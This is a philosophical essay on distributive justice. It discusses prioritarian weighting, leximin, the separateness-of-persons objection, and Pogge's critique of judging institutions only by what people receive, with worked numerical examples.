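Here wᵢ is the well-being of person i, which must be above zero, and c determines how much extra weight the worse off get. (If c is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so we add up the logarithms of well-being instead.) A small benefit to someone at level w counts in proportion to 1/w^c. If c is 0, everyone's benefits count equally and the rule is utilitarian. If c is 2, a small benefit counts sixteen times as much at level 10 as at level 40.

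The values of V are hard to interpret directly, so the following table converts them into the level at which a perfectly equal society would be exactly as good as A or B.

| c | Weight of a small benefit at 10, if one at 40 counts as 1 | Equal level as good as A | Equal level as good as B | Better society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 44.5 | B |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 26.8 | B |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16.2 | B |
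| 3 | 64 | 13.7 | 12.6 | A |
| 10 | about a million | 10.8 | 9.7 | A |

A overtakes B in the ranking when c reaches about 2.07. As c rises further, the equal levels approach 10 and 9, the levels of the worse-off groups, so the rule approaches maximin but never reaches it. If the worse-off group in B had 9.9 instead of 9, the rule would still rank B higher at a c of 3, and it would take a c of 4 to rank A higher. If they had 9.99, it would take a c of 5.

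Group sizes also matter, which they never do under maximin. When c is 3, A is better than B if the groups are equal in size, but B is better if the better-off group is more than about five times as large as the worse-off group.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Scheffler's difficulty about choosing the weights is serious, because we should choose B if c is 2 but A if c is 2.1, and nobody has an argument that 2.1 is right and 2 is wrong. Rawls's complaint about the minimum seems to apply here too, since someone who adjusts c until she gets the answers she likes has not explained those answers.

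She can at least find out what a given weight commits her to. Suppose the government can tax people at 40 to help people at 10, but some of the benefit is lost on the way. With c at 1, a small transfer is worth making if at least a quarter of it arrives. With c at 3, one sixty-fourth is enough. Anyone who prefers A to B has to accept transfers of which only about 6 percent arrives. If she finds a loss of 94 percent absurd, then on this formula she should choose B. Cases like these will not fix an exact value for c, but they may rule out many values.

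Many decisions do not require an exact value of c. For example, taking 5 units from each person at 40 to give 4 units to each of an equal number of people at 10 is an improvement for every c from 0.2 upward. The alternatives also involve choosing a weight. A utilitarian has chosen 0, and someone who follows maximin has chosen to let the worst off outweigh any number of others. These views are simpler, but that does not make their weights correct. Rawls concedes that "at some point we cannot avoid relying upon our intuitive judgments", but he objects that mixed conceptions resort to them too soon.

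A less familiar problem is that adding the same amount to everyone's well-being can reverse the ranking. If we add 100 to each person's level, A becomes (110, 140) and B becomes (109, 180). The gains and losses between A and B are unchanged, but with c at 3 the rule now ranks B above A, because nobody is much worse off than anyone else in proportional terms. A prioritarian who uses this formula therefore has to know where the zero of well-being is, unlike a utilitarian comparing societies of the same size.

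She also needs to know how large a benefit is. Suppose we relabel every level w as −1/w. A utilitarian who adds up the new numbers will always agree with a prioritarian who uses the old numbers and a c of 2. The two views differ only if one set of numbers measures well-being and the other does not. Harsanyi would settle which set does by asking what risks people would rationally take for their own sake. But if we use his measure, the prioritarian will sometimes reject a risk that is good for the person who would take it.

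Suppose a woman can either have 4 for certain or toss a coin for 10 or 2, and nobody else is affected. The toss would give her 6 on average. But with c at 2, the prioritarian ranks the certain option higher, because its value is −0.25 and the toss has an expected value of −0.3. Some critics say that this neglects the separateness of persons. McCarthy observes that early discussions of the priority view mostly did not mention risk. He defends the view's key idea, that benefits to the worse off matter more, but argues that the view itself fails on ethical and conceptual grounds.

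### Small gains and grave losses

Prioritarianism is on the same side of Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma as utilitarianism, because both allow enough small gains to people who are already well off to justify a terrible loss to one person. Suppose one person falls from 10 to 1 and everyone else, at 100, gains a single unit. A utilitarian accepts this if more than 9 people gain. For a prioritarian, some number of people is also always enough, though it rises with c, from just over 9,090 when c is 2 to about half a million when c is 3 and about 2.6 billion when c is 5.

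Some prioritarians may accept the trade. Governments build roads on which a few people will die so that millions can travel a little faster, and hardly anyone wants them closed. But drivers share both the risk and the convenience, whereas the person who falls to 1 suffers the whole loss and gets none of the gain.

The problem is smaller for a theory about the basic structure, because Rawls compares broad social classes, and no class of unskilled workers has half a million times as many people above it. Losses such as slavery and religious persecution would also violate the principle of equal liberty, which a consequentialist following Rawls applies first. The problem remains for a small and very poor group, perhaps 1 percent of the population. There would be 99 better-off people for every member of that group, so a c of 3 would favor Society B over Society A by a wide margin.

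She could protect that group by combining the two compromises, maximizing weighted well-being above a minimum based on need. With a minimum of 5, no number of small gains could justify letting anyone fall from 10 to 1. This keeps Waldron's guarantee and also gives some priority to people just above the minimum, which restricted utility does not. The drawback is that no gain to others, however large, could justify a fall from 5 to 4.99, while a modest gain could justify an equally small fall from 5.01 to 5. A consequentialist can defend treating these falls so differently if 5 really is the level at which people can meet their needs. If needs shade gradually into wants, as they usually seem to, she will have to choose a minimum and admit that a slightly different one would have been as good.

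## Does ranking outcomes ignore the separateness of persons?

Any ranking of distributions has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it weighs them as if only one person were involved. A woman who visits the dentist accepts discomfort now to avoid worse pain later, which is sensible because both pains would be hers. Rawls argues that classical utilitarianism extends this principle of choice from one person to society. The extension relies on an impartial spectator, an imaginary observer who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own, merges them into one system and satisfies as much of it as he can. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

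Utilitarians may not actually reason by treating society as one large individual. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that many arguments for utilitarianism never do so. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, for instance, does not use an impartial spectator, and neither does ranking outcomes by leximin. The objection is more threatening if it is a claim about which trade-offs between people are wrong. It could then mean that we should not add up gains and losses across people, that we should not ignore how they are distributed, or that principles must be justifiable to each person.

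### Adding, distributing and justifying

The argument against adding benefits across people is that one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. The dentist's patient gets something back for her discomfort, but the worse-off group in Society B, at (9, 80), gets nothing back for the unit it would have had in Society A, at (10, 40), and nobody enjoys the total of 89. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rawls, "Classical Utilitarianism" and Nagel, "Equality"*, describes a radical version of this objection, on which "better" always means better *for* somebody. Neither society could then be better overall, and every consequentialist ranking, including leximin, would be meaningless. But it would also be hard to explain why we should rescue many people rather than a few.

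Leximin does not add anything up. But if the complaint is that one person's gain never makes up for another's loss, it applies to leximin as much as to summing, because choosing A over B leaves each member of the better-off group 40 units worse off. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) reports the philosopher David Brink's observation that a strict ban on uncompensated losses permits only changes that leave nobody worse off. A society at either A or B would have to stay there. Brink therefore takes the separateness of persons to forbid only *unjustified* losses, and theories of justice can then disagree about which losses those are.

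Leximin, like prioritarianism, clearly takes distribution into account. It is less clear whether leximin makes institutions justifiable to each person. According to Gibson, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks leximin follows from the claim that one person's gain cannot compensate another person. Gibson replies that this claim alone does not lead to the difference principle, and that Rawls's more fundamental concern is whether society can justify its arrangements to everyone who takes part in them. Rawls asks what could be said to a better-off man who has less than he might. He answers that this man's well-being depends on other people's cooperation, and that he can expect them to cooperate willingly only on reasonable terms.

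A consequentialist would tell the man that A is the better outcome, and he might well ask for whom it is better. She ranks outcomes from no particular person's point of view, and Rawls thought that utilitarians mistake such impersonality for impartiality. But she can add that under B somebody would have been at 9, far below his 40. This reason is about another individual, not a total, and she can give it separately to each person who has less in A than in B.

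### One child or two

Nagel's case of the parent with one healthy and one disabled child is a useful test. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, gave the children levels of 20 and 10 in the city and 25 and 9 in the suburb. Lowering the 9 to 6 makes the choice closer:

| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 6 | 31 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb, because the healthy child gains 5 there and the disabled child loses 4. Leximin ranks the city higher, and so does prioritarianism unless it gives the worse off very little extra weight.

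Now suppose the parent has one child, Cathy, who is healthy but has an even chance of developing the disability. The family must move before anyone knows whether she will. Her expected level is 15 in the city and 15.5 in the suburb, so the suburb is slightly better for her. A prioritarian who weights final levels of well-being still chooses the city, because she gives more weight to a rise from 6 to 10 than to a rise from 20 to 25. It makes no difference to her whether the rises go to two children or occur in two possible futures of one child.

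Otsuka and Voorhoeve object to this in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). In *Equality versus Priority*, they explain that if the family moves to the suburb and Cathy becomes disabled, her parent can still tell her that the move was the best choice for her, given what anyone knew. The parent of two children cannot say this to the disabled child, because the suburb was never in his interest. The two children also have competing claims, while Cathy competes with nobody. Utilitarians treat many people as if they were one, and on this view prioritarians make the opposite mistake of treating one person as if she were many.

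Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Reply to Crisp* (2011) makes explicit that the objection does not depend on Cathy's parent being right to maximize her expected well-being. Suppose the parent should give some extra weight to the possibility that Cathy will be badly off, and that a certain gamble is only just acceptable for her. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the same gamble would be wrong if one child stood to gain and another to lose, because the possible loss should count for more when it falls on someone who had no chance of the gain. Prioritarianism cannot allow this difference, since the weight it gives a benefit depends only on how well off the recipient is.

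Porter replies that prioritarians do respond to the separateness of persons, since they require much larger gains for the better off to justify a loss to somebody badly off. At most they neglect the *unity* of a person, and it is not obvious that justice must respect that unity. Suppose Emma has killed someone and deserves ten years in prison. A judge could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate release, and say the gamble was for her own sake. Somebody who believes in deserved punishment would not be persuaded, and a prioritarian who thinks justice should protect people from bad outcomes can respond to Cathy's parent in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because punishment is not usually meant to benefit the person punished, whereas the parent wants what is best for Cathy.

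Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, also questions the judgment about one person. He thinks we should be cautious when we decide for someone whose wishes we cannot discover. He then compares a choice that affects one stranger with a choice that affects two, one badly off and the other well off, when nobody knows which is which. The two choices are the same from each stranger's point of view, so he asks why a complaint that is justified in one should not be justified in the other. Otsuka and Voorhoeve face this question in a similar case of their own, where a family has two children and knows that one of them, but not which, will become disabled. They think this family should move to the city, although they allow Cathy's family to choose the suburb. Yet each of the two children faces exactly what Cathy faces, an even chance of disability and a slightly better expectation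 in the suburb. Otsuka and Voorhoeve must answer that in the larger family, moving to the suburb would help a better-off sibling instead of the disabled child. That is a real difference, but it concerns the sibling's life rather than the life of the child who complains.

Parfit nevertheless accepts that there can be a shift between one-person and two-person cases, and explains it by the people's prospects. Suppose Jack and Jill would both live to 70 with a safe treatment. With one risky treatment, Jack would have an even chance of living to 90 or only to 60, while Jill would still live to 70. Another risky treatment would give Jill the chance of living to 90 and Jack the risk of dying at 60.

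| Treatment | Jack's life expectancy | Jill's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70 | 70 |
| Jack has both the chance and the risk | 75 | 70 |
| Jill has the chance, Jack has the risk | 65 | 80 |

Both risky treatments offer 145 years in total, but when Jill has the chance and Jack the risk, more of those years go to the person with better prospects. A prioritarian can therefore object more strongly to this treatment if she gives extra weight to people who can *expect* less, as well as to people who end up with less. Williams (2012) likewise argues in *The Priority View Bites the Dust?* that the shift does not refute every version of prioritarianism.

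This reply matters to consequentialists because the value of final outcomes cannot explain the shift, since it is just as good for Jill to live to 90 as for Jack to do so. A consequentialist who wants to count the difference between the two treatments must include people's chances in her ranking, as well as what finally happens to them. Parfit gives another reason to include chances. If doctors can save only one of two similar patients, he thinks they should toss a coin, although the outcome is equally good whichever one survives.

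### Is leximin affected?

The answer depends on how leximin handles risk. A consequentialist could follow Scheffler's suggestion, look at the lowest position in each possible outcome, and choose the option where that position is highest on average. Or she could work out each person's expected level and apply leximin to those levels. Both methods lead to the suburb for Cathy and the city for Nagel's two children, so leximin seems to do better than prioritarianism.

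It does less well in a pair of cases from Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012). Albert and Bob have poor eyesight, which puts each at level 80 (the numbers are rescaled here). In the first case, if nobody intervenes, Albert has an even chance of rising to 100 or falling somewhat below 80, and Bob is unaffected. In the second, Bob has the chance of rising to 100, and Albert has only the risk of falling. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that some loss is small enough that we may let Albert take the gamble for his own sake, but too large for us to impose the risk on him for Bob's. Suppose a fall to 70 is such a loss.

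| Case | Judgment of the critics | Average lowest position | Leximin applied to expected levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathy alone | Suburb permissible | Suburb (15.5 against 15) | Suburb (15.5 against 15) |
| Nagel's two children | City | City (10 against 6) | City (10 against 6) |
| Two children, one of whom will become disabled | City | City (10 against 6) | Suburb (15.5 against 15) |
| Albert has both the chance and the risk | Gamble permissible | No gamble (75 against 80) | Gamble (85 against 80 for Albert) |
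| Bob has the chance, Albert has the risk | No gamble | No gamble (75 against 80) | No gamble (75 against 80) |

Each method conflicts with the critics' view in one case. If we judge by the average lowest position, Albert may not gamble, because the lowest position will be 70 if the gamble fails and no higher than 80 if it succeeds. If Albert were the only person, the same method would let him gamble. It is strange that he should lose this opportunity because there is someone else who is equally well off and will be unaffected.

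Applying leximin to expectations avoids this but requires sending the two children to the suburb, even though one of them is certain to end up at 6. Rawls compares the expectations of social positions, so his theory is closer to this method. But a consequentialist who refused an earlier coin toss because it was certain to leave somebody worse off will find this result hard to accept.

Combining the methods, as Parfit combines two kinds of priority, does not help. If the average lowest position comes first, Albert is still not permitted to gamble. If expectations come first, the two children still go to the suburb. Weighing the lowest position in outcomes against the lowest expectation doesn't work either, because Albert's gamble reduces the lowest position from 80 to 75 and leaves the lowest expectation at 80. To permit the gamble and also choose the city, she would have to let Albert's expected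 gain be weighed against a drop in the lowest position, which means giving up absolute priority for the worst off.

She might prefer to reject one of the critics' judgments. Each is open to dispute, and Porter doubts that most people share the judgment about one person. But she cannot claim that leximin avoids the objection merely because it does not add up people's well-being.

### Scanlon's individual objections

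T. M. Scanlon, who outlined a form of leximin in his 1973 article on Rawls, later developed a theory that does not rank outcomes. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, we compare the objection each affected person could make to it with the objections individuals could make to the alternatives. We may not combine several people's objections into a stronger one.

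In Scanlon's best-known example, which Chappell and Meissner quote, a man called Jones has an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Saving him from an hour of severe pain would interrupt a football game that a great many people are enjoying. Jones's objection to an hour of agony is stronger than any single viewer's objection to missing part of a game, so the station should help him however many people are watching.

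Leximin gives the same answer if Jones is the worst-off person involved. Now suppose Jones has had a wonderful life, and one of the viewers is destitute and miserable. If leximin compares whole lives, it lets the game continue, because this viewer is worse off than Jones even after Jones's accident. Scanlon's method still favors Jones. The difference is greater in a case that Chappell and Meissner use against maximin, a choice between giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth and preventing a nuclear war that would happen after her death. Maximin favors the lollipop as long as the war would leave nobody worse off than she is. On Scanlon's view, the war's victims have much stronger objections than she does.

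Leximin looks better in other cases. Chappell and Meissner report an example from Parfit in which we can either give a million children with cancer five more years of life each or give one adult fifty more years. If the strength of an objection depends only on how much a person stands to lose, the adult has the strongest objection. Leximin favors the children, who would otherwise have the shortest lives, and Parfit thinks this is clearly right. Scanlon could say that people who are worse off have stronger objections, but he would then have to decide how much stronger.

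The same question arises for A and B. A member of the worse-off group loses 1 unit in B, and a member of the better-off group loses 40 in A. If the strength of an objection depends on the size of the loss, the strongest objection is to A, which the difference principle selects. Nagel's version of the method, also quoted by Chappell and Meissner, is to find the result that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. Nagel says this leads to absolute priority for the worst off, which makes sense if a result's unacceptability to a person depends on how badly off they are, not on how much they have lost.

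Comparing losses may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three people could have any of these distributions:

| | Ann | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Z | 30 | 10 | 50 |

In a choice between X and Y, Ann would lose 40 under Y, while the others would lose only 20 each under X. The strongest objection is to Y, so X is preferable. Similarly, Y is preferable to Z, under which Ben would lose 40, and Z is preferable to X, under which Clara would lose 40. No ranking of outcomes can reproduce these preferences, because they are circular. Leximin treats all three distributions as equally good. The circularity is not necessarily a problem for Scanlon, since he compares principles rather than outcomes, and when all three distributions are available, each faces an equally strong objection. But it does mean that a consequentialist cannot copy every theory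 of individual objections by choosing the right ranking.

Another of Parfit's arguments counts against refusing to add up different people's benefits, but not against leximin. Imagine just over a million equally well-off people. For each person in turn, somebody must choose between giving that person an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. Comparing individual objections seems to favor the year every time, so everyone ends up gaining one year. But a year is only about half a million minutes, so choosing the minutes every time would have given everyone nearly two years. Defenders of Scanlon can answer that people should object to the whole series of choices, but they then need to explain why a single choice is different. Leximin favors the minutes from the start, because giving one person a year leaves everyone else in the lowest position, while giving the others a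 minute leaves only that person there.

### Can a consequentialist respect each person?

Hare's argument that utilitarians show equal concern by giving equal weight to equal interests is also a reply to this objection. In a passage that Chappell and Meissner quote, he adds that utilitarians treat other people's interests as a prudent person treats his own, and he denies that this overlooks the separateness of persons. Utilitarians can recognize that people are separate and still add up their interests, without imagining that anyone's life belongs to anyone else.

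This is a good answer to the accusation of merging people, but it does not establish that we should add up their interests. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Nagel distinguishes three ways of treating people equally. We can give everyone the same rights against interference, give everyone's interests equal weight, or give priority to whoever has least. A consequentialist who favors leximin can agree with Hare about concern for each person and still think the most urgent claim should come first.

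Critics also complain that utilitarians value people only as containers for pleasure. *Utility and Rights* (Frey 1984) presents the worry that if only the total amount of pleasure matters, one container is as good as another, and a new person can make up for the loss of an existing one. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell illustrates the worry with a woman who has enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people. She sees that the total will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

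Chappell thinks she makes a serious mistake that utilitarianism does not require. Each person's happiness can be a separate good, in which case she has two distinct reasons of equal strength and ought to feel torn. Similarly, an art lover might use one painting to smother a fire that would destroy five others, and still regret losing that particular painting. Defenders of leximin need this reply as much as utilitarians do, because anonymity makes leximin indifferent to who occupies which position. A consequentialist can accept that indifference and still regret, for the sake of the particular people at 10 in Society A, that they are the ones with less.

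The reply does not show that every sacrifice is acceptable, since somebody could sincerely regret each loss and still impose far too many. But as Chappell and Meissner note, Brink observes that Rawls's own view also often requires uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. What leximin requires in the country of fifty million is an extreme example, but even ordinary redistributive taxes impose losses on some people for the sake of others.

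A consequentialist who adopts Rawls's principles and their order therefore imposes the same losses on the same people as he does. If those losses fail to respect the separateness of persons, so does his theory. The remaining disagreement is about the reason she can give to someone who has 40 in Society A and could have had 80. If she says that A is better *because* society can justify it to each person, then its justifiability is the reason to choose A, and her ranking only reflects that. To remain a consequentialist, she has to say that society can justify A to him because it is the better outcome. She must then persuade him that one more unit for someone at the bottom makes the world better than forty more for him would, without appealing to the terms on which he and that person could agree to cooperate.

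## What is missed when institutions are judged only by what people get from them?

Rawls would answer the man with 40 in Society A by appealing to terms that free and equal people could accept. The philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks that this appeal separates Rawls from consequentialists less than it seems to. Pogge (1995), in *Three Problems with Contractarian-Consequentialist Ways of Assessing Social Institutions*, puts them in the same class, because both assess institutions from the standpoint of prudent people who are going to live under them. ("Contractarian" refers here to a hypothetical contract, not to one that anybody made.)

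The two approaches can easily reach the same ranking. Harsanyi's chooser ranks societies by their average utility, as a utilitarian does, and a chooser who follows maximin ranks them by their worst position. Both choosers judge a society only by how many people would have how much.

In *John Rawls: His Life and Theory of Justice*, Pogge (2007) breaks this approach into three assumptions: institutions should be judged only by their effects, only by their effects on human beings, and only by their effects on individuals over whole lives. He calls a theory that makes all three "purely recipient-oriented". Such a theory still needs a measure of how well people are doing and a way to combine the results.

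Several theories fall outside Pogge's class. Nozick judged a distribution by its history, so he could call great poverty just if it came about through fair exchanges. Someone who cares *only* about equality would be indifferent between everyone having 5 and everyone having 10, which no prudent person would be. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, Pogge also mentions people who give weight to cultural groups beyond the interests of their members, or who think that protecting animals or places of great natural beauty can justify restricting people's freedom. A consequentialist could hold some of these views, so Pogge's class does not include every form of consequentialism.

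A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether Rawls counts as a consequentialist, because consequentialism, as people usually understand it, adds up benefits and maximizes the total. This objection depends on a narrower definition than the one used here, which includes leximin even though leximin doesn't add up benefits. The review also suggests that people in the original position might care about democratic procedures or the rule of law for their own sake. But their task is to protect the interests of the people they represent, so they need to show what those people would get from these institutions.

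Prudent people have no reason to distinguish harms that institutions inflict from harms that institutions fail to prevent. If I fear having my arm broken, I want the total chance of it to be as low as possible, and it makes little difference to me whether a police officer or a mugger would do it. Pogge thinks justice requires the distinction. He considers unemployment more unjust when a law keeps people out of work than when a badly designed economy does, even if the hardship is the same.

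### Should society compensate people for their looks?

Suppose that attractive people have better lives than unattractive people with the same income and education, perhaps because they find friends and partners more easily. (Pogge allows "attractive" to include a cheerful temper.) The worst-off are then people who are poor, badly educated and unattractive. With equal access to universities, attractive workers might have a quality of life of 12 and unattractive ones 8. If universities reserved places for unattractive applicants, the numbers might be 10 and 9. Maximin favors reserving the places. A utilitarian would also favor it if education did enough extra good for unattractive people. Pogge thinks this is plausible, because education improves their chances of a rewarding personal life.

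The same reasoning can favor people with natural advantages. If missing out on higher education made gifted people so unhappy that they were worse off than everyone else, maximin would require giving them the places.

Not everyone finds the conclusion about looks absurd. According to Pomona College's *Rawls on consequentialism*, students who discussed Pogge's article in 2008 were "unimpressed" by the objection, since colleges already consider many things besides academic merit. Most people also think society should do something for people born blind. But it seems wrong to have to compensate people for *every* natural disadvantage, including plain features and a gloomy temperament.

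Rawls measures advantage in primary goods. In *Realizing Rawls* (1989), Pogge called theories of this kind "semiconsequentialist". They rank institutions by the distributions those institutions produce, but consider only social goods, such as rights, income and education, and ignore natural ones, such as looks and intelligence. An unattractive cleaner therefore has no stronger claim than an attractive cleaner with the same income and rights. A semiconsequentialist can still take illness into account by counting "access to health care when needed" as a social good. A healthy person and a diabetic then have equal shares of that good if each can get whatever treatment they need, even though the diabetic's treatment costs more.

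The restriction solves the problem about looks, but it is hard to see why a prudent person would agree to it. She wants her life to go well, so if she might turn out to be unattractive, she will want institutions that make up for it. Rawls's later theory gives the people in the original position an interest in the success of whatever way of life the people they represent choose, and natural disadvantages clearly affect that. It is reasonable to hold society responsible for what its institutions distribute and not for what nature does, but this view about responsibility gives no reason to think that the outcome with reserved places is worse.

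A consequentialist who judges outcomes by how well people's lives go therefore can't adopt the restriction as a basic principle. She might defend it on practical grounds, since officials who graded citizens' looks would make many mistakes and humiliate people. But doctors can test for blindness quite reliably, and few blind people would feel humiliated by extra help. She will probably end up closer to Sen, who considers how well people with different bodies and minds can use their resources, than to Rawls, who compares only the resources.

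### Would the worst off want fair opportunity?

Fair equality of opportunity is harder to defend from this standpoint, even if we count only social goods. Pogge imagines a society in which a tenth of the population is upper class and the rest is lower class. Talent and ambition are equally common in both classes, but few lower-class parents can pay for a good education. The society could spend enough on schools to give all children the same chances. The following table gives people's lifetime shares of income and similar goods, with the percentage of the population in each position.

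| Born into | Adult class | Without fair opportunity | With fair opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper class | Upper class | 180 (9%) | 162 (1%) |
| Upper class | Lower class | 110 (1%) | 99 (9%) |
| Lower class | Upper class | 170 (1%) | 153 (9%) |
| Lower class | Lower class | 100 (89%) | 90 (81%) |

Without the reform, a child from the lower class has 1 chance in 90 of joining the upper class, and a child from the upper class has 9 chances in 10 of staying there. With the reform, both have 1 chance in 10 of being in the upper class. But the reform also makes each position worth 10 percent less, partly because the schools are expensive and partly because people work less hard when they can no longer buy their children a head start. The upper class already had enough competent people to fill the top jobs, so the reform barely raises productivity.

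People born into the lower class who stay there get 90 instead of 100. Michael Green, who wrote the Pomona College notes, similarly thinks they would be better off if society saved most of the money and gave it to them. Lower-class children also lose on average, since their expected share falls from about 100.8 to 96.3.

Other principles share this result with maximin. If we line up the members of each society from poorest to richest, the person at each position has less after the reform. Someone who accepts anonymity and strong Pareto, two of the conditions that support leximin, must therefore rank the reformed society lower if she looks only at these shares. A utilitarian and a prioritarian would do the same. The three-step ranking, which puts opportunity before leximin, favors the reform, but the consequentialist has to explain why.

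An anonymous ranking, which considers only how many people have how much, also fails to reflect some inequalities that don't lower the total people receive. Suppose two societies have the same good and bad jobs, but women do nearly all the bad ones in one society and half of them in the other. An anonymous ranking will treat the two as equally good.

She could try to include opportunity among the things people get. Rawls originally listed opportunities as a primary good, and he valued education partly because it lets people enjoy their culture and take part in public life. Pogge agrees that education has this value but doubts that this value supports equal chances for different classes. Prudent people would accept unequal schooling if it improved the education of the least educated. If they cared instead about not having less education than others, they would want everybody to have the same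 amount, regardless of talent. Rawls requires neither arrangement as a rule, only equal prospects for people with the same talent and motivation.

The effect on self-respect may be more important. Working-class children who know they will never go to university may feel like second-class citizens. Pogge answers that people who are excluded for lack of talent may suffer at least as much. He suspects that our sense of justice is biased here, because intelligent and educated people have shaped it, and they sympathize more with clever poor people than with hard-working people who lack talent.

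*In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* (2018) explains the difference better. People with small toes might happen to be worse off than others, but nobody's social standing depends on toe size, as it often has on skin color. Fair opportunity protects people's standing as free and equal citizens, so it applies to race, gender and class but not to toe size. A consequentialist could count equal standing as a good, and I think this is her most promising reason for wanting the reform. The difference between 1 chance in 90 and 9 chances in 10 is large enough for everybody to notice. But she would also have to show that equal standing outweighs any loss of income, and that even small differences in opportunity damage it. Small differences are much less likely to do so.

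Pogge considers one more reason: badly off parents might want better chances for their children. This could support equal opportunity across classes and races, because a poor parent's children start out poor and a Black parent's children are usually Black. But it does not support equal opportunity across genders, because badly off parents have about as many sons as daughters, so on average they gain nothing when society stops favoring men. Even if fair opportunity always made the worst off richer, he thinks this would not explain why it matters in itself, since fair opportunity would then be just a useful by-product of pursuing something else.

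### Arneson's alternative

The philosopher Richard Arneson proposed giving up fair opportunity as an independent principle in *Against Rawlsian Equality of Opportunity* (1999), which *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* quotes at length. He complained that "fairness to talent trumps fairness to the worst off" in Rawls's system. In one example, highly talented children from upper-middle-class families have slightly worse prospects than equally talented children from the very richest families. Rawls's ranking of principles seems to require society to correct this before spending anything to raise the incomes of the poorest.

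Arneson would judge inequalities of opportunity by their effects on people's lives, giving priority to the worse off. He also suggests a separate principle against wrongful discrimination. Other things being equal, this principle allows discrimination that neither expresses hostility nor significantly harms anyone. His proposal should appeal to a consequentialist who finds Pogge's argument convincing, because she would no longer have to explain why open careers matter more than money.

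Arneson's critic replies that priority for the worse off would permit any discrimination that helped them efficiently enough, such as a university's cap on Jewish students. A prioritarian can answer that the rejected students' losses count too, and will often be larger than anyone's gain. Someone who uses leximin cannot give this answer unless the rejected students are among the worst off. A consequentialist who wants to keep the difference principle therefore has more reason than Arneson to keep a separate rule against discrimination. Arneson's own rule would condemn a cap motivated by hostility, but partly because of that attitude, which is not something the rejected students receive.

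The 2018 article also makes Rawls's order less demanding. It follows a distinction of Pogge's and interprets the priority of fair opportunity as a claim about what a fully just society would be like, not as a schedule for reform. A government could then help very poor people before dealing with minor inequalities of opportunity. This is a sensible answer to the example about rich children, but it does not affect the comparison in the table, where we have to say which of two finished designs for a society is more just.

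Dropping fair opportunity would still depart from Rawls's principles and their order. It might depart less than dropping equal liberty would, because Rawls wrote in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* that he was unsure whether fair opportunity should have such strong priority over the difference principle.

### Crime and punishment

Pogge's most disturbing examples come from criminal law, and one of them is Rawls's own. In his case, religious communities are close to armed conflict, and the government makes gun possession a crime to remove guns from circulation. It convicts anyone who has a gun in their home or on their property, unless they can prove that somebody else put it there. This is a strict liability law, so people can be guilty of something they neither intended nor could have prevented. Rawls thought citizens could accept such a law because "the risks to their liberty on any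 other course would be worse".

The same reasoning could justify convicting people on weaker evidence. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of going to prison for somebody else's crime, and a 100 in 10,000 risk of suffering a crime that is equally bad for them. Lowering the standard of proof might raise the first risk to 5 in 10,000 and, by putting more criminals in prison, reduce the second to 90. The total risk would fall from 101 to 95 in 10,000. A prudent person would accept the change, although five times as many innocent people would go to prison.

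Pogge uses drunk driving as an example, with figures from a book published in 1992. Around 1990, about 43,000 people died on American roads each year, roughly half of them in accidents that involved somebody who was drunk. By the lowest estimate Pogge found, there would have been 10,000 fewer deaths a year if nobody had driven drunk. At that rate, each resident had about a 1 in 400 chance of dying because of drunk driving over seventy years.

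Now suppose that the death penalty for drunk driving would halve these deaths and lead to 500 executions a year (both figures are invented). A resident's chance of dying on the road because of drunk driving would fall from 1 in 400 to 1 in 800, and the chance of being executed would be 1 in 8,000. Prudent people would prefer the combined risk, about 1 in 730, to the original 1 in 400. Some drunk drivers might shoot at the police because they had little left to lose, but the total risk would stay below 1 in 400 even if this caused quite a few deaths. The argument treats the deaths of guilty and innocent people as equally bad. Giving innocent lives more weight would usually make the executions even easier to justify.

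Restricting the measure to social goods makes no difference, because freedom from assault and freedom from wrongful imprisonment are both among Rawls's basic liberties. Rawls did say that citizens could accept the gun law "at least if the penalties imposed are not too severe". Pogge asks where this limit comes from. If only the death penalty could prevent a civil war, the same comparison of risks would support it.

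Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, argues that judging institutions only by what people get from them overlooks the fact that citizens also impose laws on one another. He accepts that as recipients we may not care whether officials or criminals harm us. But officials act in our name, so we are more deeply involved in a wrongful execution than in a death that the police failed to prevent. He wants a theory of justice to balance our perspective as recipients with our perspective as people who impose the laws. On this view, the state may adopt laws under which some innocent people will suffer, as they do under every workable system of criminal law, but only to prevent *considerably* more harm from other sources. This fits the common view that governments may sometimes impose conscription or quarantine.

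### Can a ranking include how a harm comes about?

A consequentialist might accept some of these conclusions. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so society already accepts some wrongful convictions in return for protection from crime. Pogge himself thinks that serious and repeated drunk driving deserved much heavier punishment than it received in 1995.

She can also point out that governments exaggerate threats and abuse their powers. Pogge agrees that prudent people would allow for this and give officials less authority than a simple comparison of risks suggests. This danger is a strong practical reason to demand good evidence in court. But it is one more risk to include in the total, and the harsher law could still carry less risk overall.

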